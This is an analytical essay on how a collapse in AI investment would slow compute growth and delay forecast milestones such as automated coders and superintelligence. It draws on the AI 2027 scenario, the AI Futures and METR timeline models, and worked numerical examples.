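The growth rate g in the rule covers only R&D compute, which a developer can raise or lower without buying or selling chips. Suppose a developer's total compute stays fixed and half of it goes to R&D. If customers leave and the developer raises the R&D share to 80%, it gains as much R&D compute as it would normally add in five months. If it needs revenue and cuts the share to 25%, it loses almost eight months of normal growth.

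Developers could also move compute from experiments to training. Only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went into experiments. Using all of its R&D compute for final training runs would make them ten times as large, which is 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that developers could keep up that pace for another one or two years by reallocating compute.

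That would leave no compute for experiments, however. A more realistic even split would make the final runs five times as large and cut experiments by 44%. With Whitfill and colleagues' values, effective compute would be 2.9 times as high, equal to about half a year of normal progress. OpenAI could easily have made this change in 2024 but didn't, which casts a little doubt on the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company's spending shows what it believes each input is worth, so OpenAI may value experiments more than these numbers imply.

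### AI that speeds up its own development

The simple rule would fail if AI became good enough at research to keep improving itself without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort produces better methods, and better methods produce more capable AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of methods on capability > 1

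They estimate the first term at about 1, because methods and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. The second term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

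The current figure seems to be lower. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, so this works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. An initial improvement then leads to a second 56% as large as the first, a third 31% as large as the first, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the initial improvement. This loop speeds up progress, but progress still depends on compute and staff. If all the inputs grew half as fast, the initial improvements would come half as fast, and so would the total. The Whitfill rule could therefore still be roughly right even when AI is helping a great deal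 with research. It would stop holding once the product rose above 1.

AI systems that do research also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a bust, this work would compete with experiments and training for chips. Extra AI labour may also run out of useful things to do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more.

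In another feedback loop, a better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys compute for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers still depend more on investors' expectations than on revenue. A bust would reduce the new money each improvement brings in, so it could slow progress even if AI systems were as good at research as before.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a group of organisations can have self-amplifying progress even if none of them could achieve it alone, because they learn from one another's improvements. A bust that closed several laboratories, or made the survivors more secretive, might weaken this effect. The paper also shows that rising research difficulty can end self-amplification, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. It may therefore be hard to tell whether AI development has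 become less dependent on investors until they withdraw.

### How two larger models treat compute

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading developer as AI takes over first its coding and then its choice of experiments, until the developer has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental work. With typical settings, the earlier model used for *AI 2027* gave January 2027 as the date for an AI that could replace the best coders, while the AI Futures Model gives December 2031. Assuming slower growth in the developer's compute and staff added about one of these five years. Recognising that experiments need compute as well as labour added about another, as did new estimates of how time horizons grow. Assuming smaller benefits from early AI assistance added about two.

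These changes suggest that compute matters even in a model where most progress usually comes from software, although they don't simulate a bust. How much it matters depends on an uncertain guess about how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader who had talked to the modellers reported that their 90% range for this speedup was 2 to 201 times. At the low end, a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back research almost regardless of how many AI coders a developer had. At the high end, the coders could make up for much of the shortage.

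In 38% of the simulations, once AI has taken over all the research, improvements in its research judgement are enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, with no extra compute. In those simulations, a bust at that stage might hardly matter. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only judgement improved, so more compute would be valuable.

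In the same discussion, a reader noticed that changing the settings to make AI coders arrive later also lengthened the time from AI coders to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers suspected the cause was slower compute growth in later years of the forecast. To check, he changed a different setting so that the coders arrived at almost the same late date, around the end of 2039, and superintelligence again took just over four years. He later added that another part of the model might also contribute. If slower compute growth is the main reason, a bust that delayed AI coders by two years would delay superintelligence by more than two years.

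Thomas Kwa built the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. He assumed that compute would grow 2.6x a year until 2029, 2x in 2030, and gradually more slowly after that. In the median run, AI still takes over more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. On its own, this result might suggest that slower compute growth would cause little delay. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will show superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress "hits a wall".

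His wall would require growth in compute and staff to slow around 2030, researchers to find no breakthrough in the design of AI systems, and developers to run out of new ways to turn spending into better performance. A bust could directly cause only the first of these, although a shortage of money would also make it harder to search for breakthroughs and new ways to improve performance.

METR's result is weak evidence about a severe bust, though, because compute follows the same path in every run. The model gives compute between 65% and 88% of the weight in research, and labour the rest. Kwa found that changing this share had little effect on the date, which he attributed to compute and AI labour both growing fast. Compute would not grow fast in a bust, so the share could matter much more.

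The timing of a bust would therefore affect both which milestones were delayed and by how much. If investors withdrew in 2027, the shortage would come before AI takes over coding or research in the typical runs of either model, while developers still depended heavily on compute. If they withdrew in 2031, the shortage would come in 2032 or later. By then AI might be doing most of the research, and the delay would depend on how much it could discover with the machines it already had.

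## What forecasters and scenario writers say a crash would do

Most published AI timelines leave out a financing bust, so readers who expect one have to adjust the dates themselves. The few who have discussed how much to adjust them disagree, partly because a crash could both delay AI and be a sign that AI was already going badly.

### The money in *AI 2027*

A supplement to AI 2027 by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, gives yearly figures for the money behind the story.

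| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI data centres | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Leading company's revenue | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Leading company's compute costs | 16 | 40 | 100 |

On these figures, the leading company's revenue covers its compute bill from 2026, so it could keep renting as many machines even if it lost its investors. But data-centre spending over the three years is $2 trillion, ten times the company's revenue, and cloud companies and their lenders would have to provide most of it. In the scenario, investors also value the company at about $1 trillion in 2026.

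Spending and valuations have so far kept pace with the scenario. The largest hyperscalers plan more capex for 2026 than the $600 billion in the table, though not all of it is for AI, and OpenAI has been seeking a valuation above $1 trillion.

OpenAI's revenue also started close to the scenario's figure, at about $13 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The later growth looked much less likely when the scenario came out. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called its forecast of $140 billion in 2027 implausible because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029.

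FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) described how OpenAI could get most of the way. It projected that OpenAI's annualised revenue would grow from $6.6 billion in early 2025 to about $95 billion in mid-2027. Two-thirds of the 2027 figure would come from agents, AI systems that do whole tasks with little supervision, and revenue from them would have grown 125-fold in just over two years. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, so its projection was not an independent check.

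In late 2026 FutureSearch still expected $95 billion by mid-2027, up from about $50 billion at the end of September. That would put OpenAI's revenue for all of 2027 at around $100 billion, about 30% less than in the scenario. Another company might do better. In March 2026, traders on a play-money forecasting site gave a 70% chance that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026 (Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*), and by May Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $45 billion.

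The scenario looks too optimistic about OpenAI's costs. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to lose about $64 billion in 2026 under standard accounting rules, which count some non-cash expenses. According to PitchBook (2026), OpenAI projects that its operations will use $63 billion of cash in 2027. In the scenario, the fictional company's revenue exceeds its compute costs by $40 billion that year. A bust would therefore hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt the fictional company. Anthropic, which in 2025 expected to break even in 2028, is closer to the fictional company.

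### Will investors pay for the rest?

Investors who have funded AI so far may not want to fund everything that *AI 2027* describes. Many of them probably hope to own the next Google or Meta and give little thought to superintelligence. If money became tight, they would want profits sooner, and a developer can raise profits quickly by cutting research. It would also have reason to favor products it can sell today, such as customer-service agents, over an AI that does research, which earns little until it works.

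Some evidence suggests that investors think this way. PitchBook lists several reasons why OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, including that its 2025 losses would have appeared beside Anthropic's first profit. But sceptics who made this argument in spring 2025 expected investors to force a change within 12 to 18 months, and investors have instead funded record spending.

Work on profitable coding products mostly advances AI research too, which weakens the argument's further assumption that the two goals conflict. FutureSearch attributes OpenAI's surge in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 partly to Codex, its coding agent, and a better coding agent is also a step towards an AI that can do a skilled coder's whole job. But a developer under pressure from investors would have less reason to keep working on later milestones, such as an AI that chooses which experiments to run.

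### Do later forecasts include a bust?

Transformer claims that almost no timetable for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) allows for a slowdown in investment.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, does not include a financing bust. In the story, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and the leading company develops an AI coder in early 2027 without being delayed by a shortage of money. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he expected slower progress in about four cases out of five. Leaving out a bust makes sense in a story about unusually fast progress.

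The AI Futures Project's later model, from December 2025, allows for a gradual slowdown. The group built it partly because the inputs to AI progress won't keep growing at the same rates forever, and named investment as one possible limit, along with chips, energy and recruitment. Even so, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

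In August the group clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This leaves out government intervention, which is the update's example, and presumably a loss of funding as well. A real-world forecast would therefore have to add the chance of a bust. The new version of the model also simulates the leading developer's training run so that the group can study policies that reduce compute, and somebody could use it to study a bust in the same way.

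Two Epoch AI papers come closest to including investors' doubts. *AI 2030* argues that present trends could continue until 2030 and names a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* goes further, with investors funding one modest step at a time in its main forecast.

Europe 2031, a more recent scenario, borrows heavily from the compute forecast in AI 2027. It also uses past growth rates, supply-chain bottlenecks and announced data-centre projects. A bust would make announced projects a poor guide, since many have not yet secured funding.

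None of these forecasts gives a date or a probability for a sudden bust, so Transformer is right on that point, but it exaggerates when it says that they make no allowance for slower investment. There also seems to be no survey or forecasting market on when a milestone would arrive if AI investment collapsed. The Manifold market covers several of *AI 2027*'s predictions but has no question about a crash.

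### How much delay people expect

The best reason to expect a modest delay is that leading developers may soon earn enough to pay for a lot of compute themselves. A forum discussion, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, includes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic could each reach about $100 billion in revenue by selling AI not much better than today's to more people. Using a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so each could afford about 5 gigawatts.

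That would still be a slowdown, because on the current trend each company would have a single training system using 5 gigawatts in 2028. A company that used only half of its 5 gigawatts for training would be between seven and eight months behind, if its compute normally tripled every year. The gap would then widen, because its compute could grow only as fast as its revenue and improvements in chips allowed.

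The same estimate implies that a later bust would do more damage. By then, developers would need much more capable AI to attract enough money to stay on trend, and they would depend more heavily on debt.

In his exchange with a reader about capacity already under construction, Todd gave another reason to expect a small effect. AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenue does not depend heavily on the economic cycle, though this is less reassuring now that they borrow more. The reader thought a crash would also discourage people from joining the field, which would slow the search for better methods as well as the growth of compute.

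Governments might also replace some of the lost money. If American officials thought China was about to overtake American developers, they could fund one of those developers or order its chips. This would help the developer they chose and perhaps nobody else.

According to Transformer, a crash would probably delay existing timetables if it scared off the larger group of investors who care about ordinary returns. A few wealthy believers could keep buying compute, but they would have to replace a lot of other investors' money. *AI 2027* projects $1 trillion of data-centre spending in 2027, far more than one or two such buyers could pay.

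Some people expect a long delay in AI after a crash because they think the technology itself is failing. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that developers cannot scale up reinforcement learning much further, because the next large step would need an infeasible share of the world's electricity. It also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. If that is right, the delay would happen even without a crash.

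The survey is weak evidence about the dates in scenarios, because current methods could produce an automated coder even if they fall short of general intelligence. AI also progressed quickly in 2026, which would be unlikely if scaling had already stopped working. The AI Futures Project's August update estimates that AI has been progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### A crash as a cause and as evidence

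People who expect AI to arrive later if there is a crash may think the crash would reduce compute, or may see it as a reason to think less of the technology. Most probably mean some of each, so a forecast of what happens after a crash usually overstates the delay that the crash itself would cause.

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether current methods will work well. A milestone will arrive in 2030 if they do and in 2038 if they disappoint. A crash would add two years in either case, but a crash is much more likely if the methods disappoint.

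| | Methods work well | Methods disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a crash in this case | 20% | 80% |
| Milestone without a crash | 2030 | 2038 |
| Milestone with a crash | 2032 | 2040 |

The total chance of a crash is 38%, with 14% from the first case and 24% from the second. After a crash, the forecaster would put the chance that the methods disappoint at 24 ÷ 38, or 63%, and expect the milestone in 2037 on average. Without a crash, that chance would be 10% and the average date would be late in 2030. The averages are more than six years apart, even though the crash causes a delay of only two years.

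If the forecaster knew that the crash had nothing to do with AI, the average date would move by exactly two years. A crash that followed a sharp rise in government bond yields might be an example. Some of the falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 were unrelated to AI, since they followed an election and a chief executive's resignation.

Dates conditional on a crash can also understate the delay it would cause. If rapid progress frightened voters into restricting data centres, and the restrictions caused the crash, crashes would be more common when the technology was doing well.

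A survey could isolate the delay from lost money by asking forecasters to imagine that lenders withdrew for a stated reason unrelated to AI, with the technology exactly as good as it is now. Answers to a question about any crash would also reflect bad news about the technology.

The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of three guides to when an automated coder will arrive. In a bust, a developer could lose customers who had been paying with investors' money while its AI kept improving. A forecaster who inferred capability from revenue would then predict too late a date for the automated coder.

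### Writing a bust into a scenario

A scenario writer has to choose when investors cut funding, by how much and for how long. The writer can then work out how much compute each developer can still afford.

In the invented example below, a developer plans to double both its revenue and its compute spending every year. A quarter of its revenue goes on staff and other costs. Investors stop all funding for two years from the start of 2028, and the developer's revenue then grows by 50% a year instead of doubling.

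| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Planned outside money | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Planned compute spending | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Revenue in the bust | 80 | 120 | 180 |
| Outside money in the bust | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute spending in the bust | 100 | 90 | 135 |

*AI 2027* assumes that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Including that improvement, the developer had planned for its compute to grow 2.8x a year. In 2029 it can afford only a third of the planned amount, which puts it about a year behind schedule. Because the developer rents its machines, there is no construction lag to delay the shortage.

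The revenue in the table is a guess that the writer should check against the slower progress. According to the August update, AI developers' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so weaker models should mean fewer sales. In this example, each year of normal progress doubles revenue. The developer makes just under one year's progress between 2027 and 2029, which would bring revenue to about $155 billion instead of $180 billion.

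Lower revenue pays for less compute, which slows progress and reduces revenue further. Repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing gives revenue of about $112 billion in 2029, compute spending of $84 billion and a delay of 18 months. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because customers can keep adopting AI that already exists. A delay of 12 to 18 months would be reasonable for this developer.

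Next, the writer has to decide who gets failed companies' machines. Suppose that in the first version the developer spends $45 billion, a third of its 2029 compute budget, on a failed rival's machines at half the normal price. Its delay shrinks from about a year to nine months. But machines would be that cheap only if demand for compute had fallen, so the writer may need to reduce the developer's own revenue too. A hyperscaler that pays for compute with money from its other businesses might also take the lead from a developer that has lost its investors.

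Finally, the story needs a recovery, and the writer has to decide whether compute growth returns to its old rate, because the dates of all later milestones depend on that rate.

### Averaging over a possible bust

A forecaster who thinks a bust has a 40% chance of happening and would delay a milestone by two years should move the mean date later by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 years, or almost ten months. This holds for any original forecast, provided a bust is equally likely, and would cause the same delay, whether the milestone was going to arrive early or late.

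The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and a possible bust can move it by anywhere from zero to the full two years. Suppose a forecaster gives 2029 a 90% chance and 2040 a 10% chance. With a possible bust, the chance of 2029 falls to 54%, so the median is still 2029. If the original chance of 2029 was only 60%, it falls to 36%, and the median moves to 2031. Most real forecasts spread the chances more smoothly over many years, so their medians usually move by about 0.8 years.

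The adjustment is smaller if the milestone may arrive before the shortage of compute begins. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the August update, gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. If a bust began to reduce compute in that month, it could cause a delay only in the 40% of cases where the coder had not yet arrived. A 40% chance of a two-year delay would move the mean by 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.32 years, or about four months. The median would not move, because it falls before 2030.

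The mean would move further if busts were more likely when the technology disappoints, because those are mostly the cases in which the coder has not arrived by 2030. With a 70% chance of a bust in those cases, the mean would move by almost seven months.
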